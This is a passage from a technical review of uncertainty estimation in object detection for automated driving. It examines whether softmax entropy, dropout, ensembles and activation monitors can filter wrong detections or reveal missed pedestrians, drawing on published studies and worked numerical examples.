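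EfficientDet-D0, a small detector, was trained separately on two driving datasets. KITTI has comparatively clean images, and the detector made only 2 wrong detections there for every 100 correct ones. On BDD100K, which includes varied weather and times of day, it made 31 per 100. The BDD100K detector was also run on CODA, a collection of unusual road situations, to test it on unfamiliar data.

The signals compared were softmax entropy, the spread of class scores over ten dropout runs, the box variance predicted by the network itself, and the disagreement between dropout runs about the box. Each was tested with and without calibration, and the box measures were also tested with and without dividing by box size. On both KITTI and BDD100K, entropy and the size-corrected box uncertainty best separated correct from wrong detections, but the values for the two groups still overlapped substantially.

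The highest removal rates came from a weighted sum of entropy and box uncertainty, with weights chosen by an automatic search:

| Dataset | Wrong detections removed, dropout model | Wrong detections removed, single-run model |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 72% | 71% |
| BDD100K | 38% | 38% |
| CODA | 46% | 44% |

Such figures describe the weighted combination of measures, though people sometimes quote them as if they described entropy alone. The combination removed 3 to 12 percentage points more wrong detections than the separate measures or an unweighted sum. Entropy was the most useful single measure on KITTI and CODA, while box uncertainty mattered more on BDD100K, where the detector placed its boxes less accurately. The figures are averages over six IoU thresholds for a correct detection, from 0.5 to 0.75. A stricter threshold counts slightly misplaced boxes as errors, which class entropy is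 poorly suited to finding. The search for the best combination gave entropy more weight at 0.5 than at 0.75.

The rates may be somewhat optimistic, because Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues chose the threshold and the weights using the validation annotations and describe no separate set of images for checking the result. The rates also depend heavily on how many correct detections an engineer is willing to lose. Keeping 98% of the correct detections instead of 95% roughly halved the number of wrong detections removed.

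Calibration and size correction made a large difference. Without them, filtering by uncertainty removed at most 15% of the wrong detections on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K. The BDD100K figure is below the 5% that a random filter would achieve. One plausible reason is that raw pixel deviations tend to be higher for large, close objects, which a detector usually gets right.

Dropout, by contrast, contributed almost nothing. The search gave a weight at or near zero to the disagreement between runs about the box, and the single-run model did about as well as the dropout model. Processing an image took 190 milliseconds with dropout and 35 without it. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in the extra 155 milliseconds. The model that predicts its own box variance needed only 32 milliseconds. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) proposes a way to get several predictions from DETR-type detectors with less computation.

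### Rejected detections become missed objects

A filter only deletes boxes, so it cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed. Deleting a correct box causes a miss unless another box on the same object remains and counts as the detection instead.

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 correct and 310 wrong detections and misses 200 objects. The ratio of wrong to correct detections is that of BDD100K, while the number of misses is invented. A filter removes 38% of the wrong detections and 5% of the correct ones, and no surplus boxes step in:

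| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 1,000 | 950 |
| Wrong detections | 310 | 192 |
| Missed objects | 200 | 250 |
| Precision | 76% | 83% |
| Recall | 83% | 79% |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Filtering raises precision by seven points and the F1 score slightly, which would be a small improvement on a benchmark, but it also increases the number of missed objects by a quarter. In the terminology of *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), the 192 wrong detections that pass the filter are "false acceptances", and the 50 correct ones that it rejects are "withheld".

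The loss of recall is easy to understate. The recall inequality printed by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues keeps the number of misses at its old value after filtering. In this example that would give 950 / (950 + 200), or 82.6%, as if the 50 withheld objects had vanished from the road. With those objects in the denominator, recall is 950 / 1,200, or 79.2%. Their formula for the F1 score does count the withheld objects, and it leads to a useful condition. If a filter keeps a share $i$ of the $C$ correct detections and removes a share $m$ of the $W$ wrong ones, and the detector had already missed $M$ objects, the F1 score does not fall as long as

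$$(1-i)\,(C+W+M)\le m\,W$$

In the example, the left side is 5% of 1,510, or about 76. The filter removes 118 wrong detections, so the condition holds. The condition is much harder to meet when a detector makes few mistakes. With 1,000 correct and 20 wrong detections, as on KITTI, a filter that removes 72% of the wrong ones catches only 14 and also removes 50 correct ones. The F1 score falls, even though the filter removes a larger share of the wrong detections than the 38% in the example.

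The F1 score also weights a miss and a wrong detection equally, but in a car they rarely do equal harm. The filter in the first example removes 118 wrong detections and creates 50 misses, or about 2.4 wrong detections per miss. It therefore does more harm than good if a miss is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrong detection. A miss is surely much more harmful than that when the object is a pedestrian on the road ahead, although it may be less so for a distant parked car. An engineer could avoid the extra misses by keeping uncertain boxes in the list and marking them as doubtful, but the planning software would then have to handle the marked boxes sensibly.

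### Does entropy do better than the confidence score?

Every detector already provides a confidence score, so entropy is only worth using if it adds something. Riedlinger and colleagues made this comparison with the detector YOLOv3 on three datasets. Pascal VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs and KITTI contains street scenes. For the methods that yield many measurements per box, they trained a meta-classifier. The AUROC values were:

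| Information about the detection | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.965 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.948 |
| All class probabilities | 0.938 | 0.829 | 0.971 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 runs | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.976 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.969 | 0.890 | 0.980 |
| MetaDetect (overlapping candidate boxes) | 0.958 | 0.872 | 0.982 |
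| Gradient-based scores | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| Dropout, ensemble, MetaDetect and gradients together | 0.980 | 0.917 | 0.987 |

Entropy is slightly better than the score on Pascal VOC and clearly worse on the other two datasets. Even the small advantage on Pascal VOC is doubtful. Riedlinger and colleagues also computed average precision, which gives more weight to whether the most trusted detections are correct. By that measure, the score beat entropy on all three datasets (69.6 against 61.9 on Pascal VOC).

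A likely explanation is that softmax entropy leaves out YOLOv3's separate output for whether a box contains any object. A patch of wall may look more like a chair than like any other class, so its box has low entropy even though the separate output correctly indicates that there is probably no object there.

The values in the table are high partly because the task includes many easy cases. The KITTI test included boxes with scores as low as 0.0001, far below what a vehicle would normally act on. It is easy to rank a low-scoring box on the road surface below a clearly visible car. An AUROC of 0.965 on this mixture doesn't mean that the signal would separate errors equally well among boxes scoring above 0.5.

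Methods that use more than the class probabilities of one box do considerably better. On COCO, gradients raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.881, and all the methods together reached 0.917. Adding gradients to the other three methods improved the result on every dataset, so gradients provide some information that the others don't. The gains are largest for weaker detectors, whose scores leave more room for improvement. Faster R-CNN's score had an AUROC of 0.838 on COCO, and gradients raised it to 0.914. For Cascade R-CNN, a stronger detector with a larger backbone, the score alone reached 0.941. Gradients alone were slightly worse, and gradients combined with MetaDetect reached only 0.948.

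Riedlinger and colleagues looked at pedestrians separately, because an average over all classes can hide a poor result for the class that matters most. Their KITTI test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. If an engineer accepts missing about 100 of them, or about one in eleven, a meta-classifier using gradients or MetaDetect gives close to 100 fewer wrong detections than the confidence score, and the full combination gives about 250 fewer. Riedlinger and colleagues did not plot entropy alone in this test.

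These methods are not necessarily too slow to use. On the same graphics card, plain YOLOv3 processed 43 images per second, the version that used gradients from the last layer processed 35, and the dropout version processed 31 with its 30 runs in parallel. The ensemble processed only 9 because its five networks ran one after another.

### Misplaced boxes and boxes on nothing

For braking, a slightly misplaced box matters much less than a ghost detection, so it would help if uncertainty could tell them apart.

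Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, using a network that draws a box around each object and outlines its pixels. They ran the network with dropout 10 or 100 times on each image from COCO and NuImages, a driving dataset, and grouped the results by object. For each group, they calculated the average and spread of the two highest class scores, the spread of the box edges and outlines, and the agreement between box and outline. They did not use entropy itself, but the two highest class scores contain much of the same information.

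A classifier then had to assign each group to one of five categories. A detection could be correct, have the right class but a misplaced box (IoU between 0.1 and 0.5), have a good box but the wrong class, have both faults, or match nothing. The last category also included duplicates.

Few of the criteria were informative on their own. The best box criterion was how well the boxes from separate runs overlapped with their average. Its rank correlation with the true IoU was 0.18 on COCO and 0.35 on NuImages with ten runs, rising to 0.33 and 0.50 with 100 runs. Using all the criteria together worked better than using any subset, and the best classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.5 with ten runs. It had particular trouble distinguishing misplaced boxes from boxes that matched nothing, the distinction that matters for braking. The exact scores warrant some caution because the paper prints almost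 identical values for two very different datasets.

More dropout runs did not solve the problem. Going from 10 to 100 runs on COCO reduced missed objects from 6,441 to 5,926, but increased detections that matched no object from 37,675 to 42,935. Each recovered object came with about ten additional false detections on COCO and between three and four on NuImages.

Heidecker and colleagues got better results with a more modest use, choosing images for training. They started with a quarter of the NuImages training data and, in each later round, added only images in which the classifier had flagged at least one difficult detection. The final network did better than one trained on all the data. However, the method left out few images, because the classifier flagged something in nearly every one, and about 90% ended up in the training set. They had not yet checked whether the improvement was statistically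 consistent.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors still need such tests. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the YOLO family up to YOLO27, cautions that the usual confidence and box outputs are not necessarily calibrated measures of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) compares three sampling methods, which introduce randomness into Faster R-CNN, YOLO and the transformer detector RT-DETR. The methods are ordinary dropout, a variant that switches off connected regions of a feature map, and stochastic depth, which skips entire blocks of layers. They were tested on COCO and COCO-O, a version with shifted image styles. On one of the measures used, an indicator scores better if rejecting the most uncertain detections makes the remaining ones more accurate.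 Stochastic depth was slightly better than dropout on this measure and on calibration, but it still needs several runs per image.

The most direct recent evidence on class entropy comes from a study that does not compute entropy at all. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, took a finished Faster R-CNN and trained a small model to rescore its person candidates before non-maximum suppression. They varied the information that this model received and tested it on 320 images from CrowdHuman, which shows people in crowds. Each version got a threshold chosen on other images so that it found as many people as possible within the same limit on unmatched detections:

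| Information about each candidate | People found, of 7,278 | Unmatched detections |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" and "background" probabilities | 5,767 | 1,423 |
| All 91 class probabilities | 5,708 | 1,424 |
| All class probabilities and box geometry | 5,719 | 1,408 |
| The same, plus agreement with the detector's own reported boxes | 5,994 | 1,504 |

Class entropy is calculated from the 91 probabilities, so the second model had all the information that entropy contains. It found 59 fewer people than the model with only two probabilities, at practically the same number of unmatched detections. This makes it unlikely that the spread over the other classes holds a strong hidden signal about people, but it doesn't prove that entropy is useless here, because a small model trained on limited data may not discover a helpful formula by itself. The table for YOLOv3 on COCO also suggests that there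 is no strong signal, since all the class probabilities together did no better than the score.

The useful information came from the surrounding boxes. Adding three numbers that describe how a candidate agrees with the boxes the detector already reports yielded 275 more detected people and 96 more unmatched detections. On another 319 images, Zhou and Jia tested a model with statistics about neighbouring candidates, adapted from MetaDetect. It found 6,002 of 7,246 people, compared with 5,848 for the best method without a trained model, which merges overlapping boxes.

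The stage at which the new scores were applied also mattered. When Zhou and Jia applied the neighbourhood model only to boxes that had survived non-maximum suppression, it found 5,719 people with 1,406 unmatched detections. The original scores, with a better threshold and a stricter suppression limit, found 5,802 with 1,348. The two versions differ in more than one setting, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole gap. Still, a filter at the end of the process, where an engineer would most naturally put an entropy threshold, did no better than a well-chosen score threshold.

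Even the successful versions missed some people that the box-merging method had found. On those 319 images, the model with the agreement numbers found 300 people that the box-merging method had missed and lost 144 that it had found, a net gain of 156. An engineer who compared only the totals would not notice the losses.

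## Can entropy reveal pedestrians that the detector has missed?

Engineers calculate entropy for each box in the detector's output, but a missed pedestrian often has no box. In the earlier example, pedestrian D had no box at any score. If she left the scene, the list of detections and every entropy calculated from it would probably stay the same, so no indicator that depends only on this list can reveal her.

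The detector does output a box for some missed pedestrians, because the IoU rule also counts a pedestrian as missed if her box is badly placed or has the wrong class. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) sorted the objects that two detectors missed on COCO. About half (47% for Faster R-CNN and 52% for RetinaNet) had no such box. Another 40% or so had a box that overlapped the object poorly. High entropy might flag some of these misplaced boxes, but the planning software already has an obstacle at roughly the right place. Missed objects without any box are more dangerous, and finding them requires information from inside the detector.

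### Five ways to lose an object

Miller and colleagues traced each miss to the part of the detector that caused it. They ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on 4,952 photographs containing 36,335 objects from 80 classes, with a score threshold of 0.3. Faster R-CNN missed 29% of the objects and RetinaNet 33%. For each missed object, they went through the detector's internal candidates to see whether any of them fitted the object with an IoU of at least 0.5, and what scores these candidates had. This gave five mechanisms:

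| Mechanism | What happens to the object | Share of misses, Faster R-CNN | Share of misses, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background classification | a candidate fits, but no class reaches 0.3 | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Interclass classification | a candidate fits, but only a wrong class reaches 0.3 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Classifier calibration | a candidate fits and its correct class reaches 0.3, but non-maximum suppression deletes it | 7.1% | 6.6% |
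| Regressor | the initial box fits, but the adjusted box does not | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Proposal process | no initial box fits | 20.0% | 5.9% |

In the first three rows combined, a well-placed candidate existed for 77.5% of the objects that Faster R-CNN missed and 94% of those that RetinaNet missed. An engineer with access to the candidates could therefore calculate an entropy for most missed objects. Miller and colleagues did not do this, but their definitions limit the values it could take.

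In background classification, by far the most common mechanism, the candidate's pedestrian score can be anywhere between 0 and 0.3. For a detector with sigmoid scores, the binary entropy is then between 0 and 0.88 bits. Entropy can also vary widely with a softmax detector. Probabilities of 0.25 for "pedestrian", 0.2 for "cyclist" and 0.55 for "background" give 1.44 bits, while 0.98 for "background" and 0.02 for "pedestrian" give 0.14 bits. How often entropy could expose such a miss depends on how the scores are distributed below 0.3, which the published shares do not show.

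An interclass classification error gives a candidate the wrong class, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist. The candidate's entropy is high if the two classes have similar probabilities and low if "cyclist" has a probability of 0.95. This miss is often less serious for braking because the detector usually still reports a road user there. A detector trained only on pedestrians cannot make this error.

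In classifier calibration, the lost candidate scored at least 0.3, and a box with a higher score but a worse position replaced it. The lost candidate's entropy can again take almost any value, such as 1 bit at a score of 0.5 or 0.47 bits at 0.9. The surviving box may have low entropy because of its higher score, even though its position is wrong.

The regressor, the part of the network that adjusts the candidate boxes, can shift a box off the object. The candidate keeps its class scores, but its box is now in the wrong place. The entropy could be high or low, and this happens too rarely to matter much.

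Misses in the proposal process leave the least information for calculating entropy. Faster R-CNN passes only about 1,000 regions per image to its second stage, so it can lose an object before it calculates any class probabilities. The first stage may have scored a suitable region as "object" or "not object", and an engineer could calculate the entropy of that score. But the detector dropped the region because its score was low compared with others, so the entropy would often be low too. RetinaNet skips this selection and scores all its anchors, which number 163,206 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, so it loses objects this way much less often.

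These shares are for everyday photographs and change with the conditions. On ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light, RetinaNet had no proposal failures, and interclass errors rose to about 20% of misses for both detectors. On images from robots exploring underground tunnels, background classification accounted for 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. Larger backbones hardly changed the shares. Miller and colleagues did not publish separate figures for pedestrians in traffic, but background classification was the main cause of misses on three of their four datasets, so it is the most likely cause there too.

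### Why a very low score looks certain

Suppose a detector has only a pedestrian class and reports only boxes that score above 0.5. It would miss a pedestrian whose box scores 0.4. That score has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, so a monitor that reads the candidate boxes before the detector applies its threshold could flag her.

A pedestrian with a score of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.14 bits, the same as a correct detection with a score of 0.98. Binary entropy measures how uncertain the detector is about its answer, so it is equally low whether the detector is 98% sure that there is a pedestrian or 98% sure that there isn't. An alarm triggered by high entropy would therefore miss this pedestrian, although she may be the most important one to find.

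A lower score threshold would also find everything the alarm finds. Suppose the monitor flags every unreported candidate with an entropy above 0.5 bits. Binary entropy reaches 0.5 bits at a score of 0.11, so the monitor flags exactly the candidates that score between 0.11 and 0.5. An engineer could select the same boxes by lowering the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.11 and marking the additional ones as doubtful.

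An ensemble can do better if its members do not all miss the same pedestrian. Suppose one of five networks gives a pedestrian's location a score of 0.6 and the other four give it 0.02. The average is 0.136, with an entropy of 0.57 bits, so the alarm would flag her. If all five give 0.02, the entropy stays at 0.14 bits. The benefit depends on how often separately trained networks miss different people.

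### Uncertain candidates and false alarms

Lowering the threshold brings in background as well as pedestrians. Background candidates are so numerous that even if only a very small share of them have middling scores, they can outnumber the missed pedestrians.

Suppose a car records 1,000 frames in which the detector misses 20 pedestrians whose best candidate scores between 0.11 and 0.5. Each frame also contains two background candidates in this range after non-maximum suppression. An alarm at 0.5 bits then flags 2,020 candidates, of which only 20, or about 1%, are missed pedestrians. *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (2020), a study from outside object detection, calls this share the "false negative precision" and defines it as the fraction of real misses among the most uncertain negative decisions. The study also counts the misses that received low uncertainty, which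 is just as important, because a monitor can have high precision and still overlook most of the errors.

Raising the alarm threshold to 0.88 bits would flag only candidates with scores above 0.3. That would remove many false alarms, but it would also remove the alarms for every missed pedestrian with a score below 0.3, including all the background-classification misses in the study by Miller and colleagues.

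The trade-off is probably worst for small pedestrians. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) compared the scores of correct and wrong detections across levels of size, blur and contrast. The scores overlapped heavily at small sizes, while blur and contrast made little difference. Detectors were much weaker then, but a distant pedestrian still covers few pixels, and a low score for a pedestrian is hard to tell from a low score for a signpost. The ghost detections that Feifel and colleagues found at low thresholds show that newer detectors have the same problem to some degree.

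### Uncertainty for places without a reported box

A monitor can calculate uncertainty for locations in the image instead of reported boxes. The simplest way is to use the candidate boxes that the detector discarded. If the detector has several classes, the entropy of these candidates can contain more information than the pedestrian score, because it also reflects the other classes. However, in the earlier experiment by Zhou and Jia, a model with all 91 class probabilities found no more people than a model with two, so there is little reason to expect much from this extra information.

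Miller and colleagues suggest comparing the two stages of Faster R-CNN. The first stage had proposed a suitable region for every object that the second stage then classified as background, so a region with a high object score but no detection in the output might mark a missed object. However, they count an object as classified as background only if it had a well-placed candidate, which almost guarantees that the first stage had proposed a suitable region. The first stage also passes on about 1,000 regions per image, while COCO images contain seven objects on average. Most of those regions must be duplicates or background, and Miller and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms this comparison would cause.

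#### Entropy maps from segmentation

A segmentation network assigns class probabilities to every pixel of an image, so every pixel has an entropy, including those on a pedestrian whom the object detector missed. An engineer can display these values as a map and look for uncertain patches without a detection. Like the candidates, the map does not reveal confident errors. If the network confidently assigns the class "building" to pixels that show a person, their entropy is low. Entropy also tends to be high along the outlines of correctly recognised objects, where a pixel may belong to either side.

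In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2020) used entropy mainly to find wrong segments. A segment is a connected patch of pixels with the same predicted class, and they counted it as wrong if it overlapped no real object of that class. On Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, a segment's average entropy identified wrong segments with an AUROC of about 0.78 for one network and 0.77 for another. Adding other measurements, such as the segment's shape, raised both to about 0.87. These values cover only segments that the network predicted, so they do not show how well entropy finds people the network missed.

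For overlooked people, Rottmann and colleagues changed the rule that turns probabilities into a class. The usual rule selects the class with the highest probability. Their alternative, the maximum likelihood rule, divides each probability by how often the class occurs at that position in the training images:

$$\hat y_z=\arg\max_{y}\frac{f_z(y\mid x)}{\hat p_z(y)}$$

Here $f_z(y\mid x)$ is the predicted probability of class $y$ at pixel $z$ in image $x$, and $\hat p_z(y)$ is the class's frequency at that pixel position. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.05 for "human" and 0.95 for "road". If people cover this position in 2% of the training images and road covers it in 40%, the ratio of probability to frequency is 2.5 for "human" and 2.375 for "road", so the rule selects "human". The pixel's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so an alarm set at 0.5 bits would not be triggered.

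The maximum likelihood rule can find such a pixel because it needs much less evidence for a rare class than for a common one, while entropy does not depend on which class has the small probability. In the experiments, the rule left fewer people completely undetected than the usual rule did. It also wrongly marked many more areas as human, and Rottmann and colleagues list methods that produce fewer false positives among their aims for future work.

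*MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) combined a decision rule that favours people with a meta-classifier trained on uncertainty measures to remove the additional false segments. This gave a better balance between missed and falsely detected people on Cityscapes. Riedlinger and colleagues adapted the approach to bounding boxes, using a more sensitive detector followed by a filter. In both cases, the increased sensitivity recovers the missed objects, and the uncertainty measures limit false alarms.

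An object that the detector missed may have no entropy even after another method recovers it. *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (Maag, 2021) tracks objects through a video and looks for tracks that have a gap or end suddenly. For up to one second, the method places a copy of the object's last outline where the object would be if it kept moving in the same way. The network did not produce this copy, so there are no class probabilities from which to compute entropy. Maag therefore filters the reconstructed objects with other measurements, such as their size, estimated distance and average score in earlier frames.

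#### The probability that a region is empty

For planning, whether the lane ahead is free may matter more than a score for each box. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) supplements the detector's list of objects with a Poisson point process, which assigns an expected density of undetected objects to each part of the image. The density should be higher where objects are hard to detect, such as when they are far away or partly hidden. One reason for adding the process is that a model based on the list alone gives the true scene a probability of zero if it contains more objects than the list allows for, which makes the evaluation score infinite.

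*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) uses point processes to calculate the probability that a chosen region contains no object. If $\lambda(\xi)$ is the density of object centres at position $\xi$, the probability that region $A$ contains no centre is

$$P(A\text{ contains no centre})=\exp\left(-\int_A\lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\right)$$

The integral is the expected number of centres in the region. If the expected number is 0.05, the probability that the region contains no centres is 95%, and if it is 0.7, the probability is about 50%. A pedestrian whose centre is just outside the region may still reach into it, so the method also models the width and height of boxes and calculates the probability that no box touches the region.

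This formally solves the missing-box problem, because every part of the road has a defined uncertainty. But the density still comes from a trained network. If the network gives a density near zero where a pedestrian is standing, the calculated probability that the road is empty is high, and the entropy over "free or occupied" is low. The method's usefulness depends on how reliable these probabilities are for the people detectors tend to miss.

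#### One value for the whole image

An alarm could also apply to the whole frame, without locating the missed object. Such an alarm usually uses the average or maximum entropy of the boxes in the image.

Neither the average nor the maximum entropy reveals the three missed pedestrians in the earlier example. At a score threshold of 0.5, the detector reports boxes 1 and 2, with entropies of 0.40 and 0.99 bits, so the average is 0.70 bits and the maximum is 0.99 bits. Both boxes belong to pedestrian A, so these values would be the same if the other three pedestrians were absent. If the detector reports no boxes, neither value can be computed.

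Including all the candidates creates the opposite problem. The earlier RetinaNet example had about 393,000 of them. If each background candidate scores 0.001, its entropy is only 0.011 bits, but the total is nearly 4,500 bits. Each candidate that covers a missed pedestrian and scores 0.4 adds 0.97 bits. Even ten such candidates would raise the total by only about 0.2%, which normal differences between two streets could easily hide.

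The maximum entropy over all candidates does not dilute the entropy of a single pedestrian in this way. But on a busy street, almost every frame is likely to contain at least one candidate with a score near 0.5, perhaps on a poster or a bicycle, which brings the maximum close to 1 bit.

### How strongly do entropy and misses correlate?

Very few published studies report correlations between a detector's predictive entropy and missed pedestrians. There appear to be none for the pedestrian datasets CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and NightOwls, or for the data of the German research project KI Absicherung. Researchers usually sort misses on such data by visible causes. Feifel and colleagues grouped the missed pedestrians in CityPersons by size and by what was hiding them. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) lists small and partly hidden pedestrians as common misses, and describes people whose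 heads are hidden as particularly difficult to detect because they are rare in the training images. These analyses show which pedestrians are more likely to be missed, but do not relate the misses to entropy.

A thesis from Frankfurt seems at first to fill the gap. Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, examined 21 factors that might reduce the performance of pedestrian detectors and listed entropy among the four with the strongest effect. But this is the entropy of the image, a different quantity from predictive entropy. It describes how varied the grey values inside the pedestrian's box are:

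$$H=-\sum_{k=0}^{255}P_k\log_2 P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the share of pixels with grey value $k$. A box of uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits. If half the pixels are black and half are white, it has 1 bit, and the maximum is 8 bits. The detector's class probabilities play no part in the calculation.

Smajić trained six detectors, including RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and tested all six on 145,518 computer-generated images from KI Absicherung and five of them on 500 images from CityPersons. Smajić measured recall for pedestrians within 50 metres, excluding those who stood largely behind another person. A box needed an IoU of only 0.25 to count as a detection.

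On both datasets, recall rose with image entropy. The detector found pedestrians with varied clothing and clear edges more easily than those who appeared as uniform dark patches. At very low entropy, recall on the KI Absicherung images fell to zero, although the training data contained few such cases. Smajić judged the relationship from graphs and gave no correlation coefficient, explaining that many of the relationships were not linear. The graphs treat one factor at a time, so part of the effect may come from distance. Distant pedestrians cover fewer pixels and often show less detail.

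The misses occurred at *low* image entropy, so this result does not support an alarm at high predictive entropy, which is a different quantity. A car cannot directly use image entropy as an alarm either, because Smajić calculated it inside the annotated box, and a car has no such box for a pedestrian it has missed. A car could calculate contrast over the whole image, but that did not prove to be a limiting factor.

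Other reported correlations are just as easy to misread. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.83 on missed pedestrians, but this is between two versions of the same motion-based score, one calculated from an annotated box and the other from a box estimated from earlier frames. Rottmann and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.85 between measurements of a segment, including entropy, and the segment's overlap with a real object, but only for segments that the network had predicted.

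Studies of pedestrian detection with dropout do not necessarily show whether entropy can reveal missed pedestrians. In the bachelor's thesis *Towards safer autonomous vehicles*, Baratov ran a detector repeatedly on the Caltech pedestrian dataset and deleted boxes whose position varied strongly between runs. The thesis measures the effect on average precision but does not calculate class entropy or count missed pedestrians. The detector's average precision was only 6% before filtering, so its results are weak evidence about practical systems.

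### A test of confidence on missed road users

The closest available test concerns confidence scores. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to predict in which frames a detector had missed something in front of the car. The detector, CenterPoint, finds objects in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The data came from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and annotated at two frames per second.

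Yatbaz and colleagues looked only at the corridor up to 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side of its axis. They counted a frame as an error if at least one annotated road user in this corridor had no prediction of the same class within 3 metres of its centre. Predictions with scores as low as 0.1 counted. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.25%) contained such a miss. The road users belonged to eight classes, including pedestrians, bicycles, trucks and trailers, so the results are not specific to pedestrians.

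The confidence alarm gave a warning when the highest score in a frame was low. The comparison also included a monitor trained on the detector's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers calculate. For each channel of a layer, the monitor took the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles over the whole scene. A small network estimated from these numbers whether the frame contained a miss. One version used a single frame, and another used four successive frames spanning 1.5 seconds.

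| Signal | AUROC | Miss-free frames with an alarm, at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted maximum confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| The same, averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Distance to activations of miss-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained activation monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained activation monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Confidence did worse than chance at identifying frames with a missed pedestrian, because those frames tended to have higher maximum scores than the others. With a threshold chosen on separate data, the confidence alarm went off in 98.4% of the frames with a miss (its recall), but also in 99% of the others.

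Yatbaz and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and the maximum score is likely to be higher when there are more objects. A street with ten cars and two pedestrians offers more chances to miss someone than an empty road, but it probably also contains a nearby car that the detector recognises with a score of 0.95. The maximum then comes from that car and is unrelated to the missed pedestrian. Treating a *high* maximum as the warning instead would raise the AUROC to 0.564, but this would mostly be a crude way of recognising busy streets.

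The activation monitor is clearly better, but still far from usable as an alarm. At 95% recall, it catches about 872 of the 918 frames with a miss, but also goes off in about 3,870 of the 5,101 frames without one. Only 18% of its alarms are correct, barely more than the 15% that would be correct if it went off in every frame. At 50% recall, it still goes off in 24% of the frames without a miss, and about 27% of its alarms are correct. At 99% recall, none of the versions usefully separated frames with a miss from frames without one.

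The monitor performed best when it used the detector's early and middle layers together, reaching an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.637 when it used only the later layer, closer to the detector's output. The early layers may still contain traces of an object that later layers treat as background, or the monitor may have learned to recognise crowded or partly hidden scenes in general. It was not trained to locate the missed object, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

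The figure of 0.704 may be slightly optimistic, because it is the best result from seven combinations of layers that Yatbaz and colleagues compared on the test frames. They also tested only one detector on one dataset. Their definition of a miss does not distinguish a road user the detector overlooked completely from one it placed more than 3 metres off.

They tested confidence and did not calculate entropy, so the result of 0.436 does not automatically apply to entropy. It does apply to an alarm based on the lowest binary entropy among boxes scoring above 0.5, as long as every frame has such a box, because that alarm would rank the frames in the same order as inverted maximum confidence. An alarm based on the average or highest entropy could give a different result.

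The highest entropy in a frame might even predict misses better than chance just because a frame with many boxes is more likely to include a score near 0.5 and also more likely to include a miss. A test of entropy on such data would therefore need to check whether it predicts misses better than a count of the reported boxes does.

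## Why can entropy be low when the detector is wrong?

A detector can have low entropy even when it misses a pedestrian or mistakes a signpost for one, because it can be confident in either error. This confidence comes partly from the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities and partly from what training rewards. The usual remedy is calibration, which adjusts the scores to match the observed share of correct detections. Calibration makes the probabilities more accurate on average, but mostly preserves the detections' ranking by confidence.

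### What softmax discards

Softmax turns the raw class scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every raw score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Raw scores of (2, 0, 0), (10, 8, 8) and (−8, −10, −10) all give probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 and an entropy of 0.96 bits. Entropy therefore cannot distinguish high scores for all three classes, which could suggest a strong resemblance to all of them, from negative scores, which could suggest a resemblance to none. The overall level of the scores isn't necessarily informative, because a loss computed from softmax probabilities does not train the network to make it so.

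Sigmoid scores preserve the absolute level of the raw scores. Raw scores of (−8, −10, −10) become three probabilities near zero, whose binary entropies add up to less than 0.01 bits. An object that resembles none of the known classes therefore looks like background predicted with near certainty.

Entropy also depends on the scale of the raw scores. Doubling the scores from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) raises the highest probability from 0.79 to 0.96 and cuts the entropy from 0.96 to 0.26 bits. Doubling the weights in a network's last layer would have this effect on the same image, without giving the detector any new evidence.

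### Far from the training data

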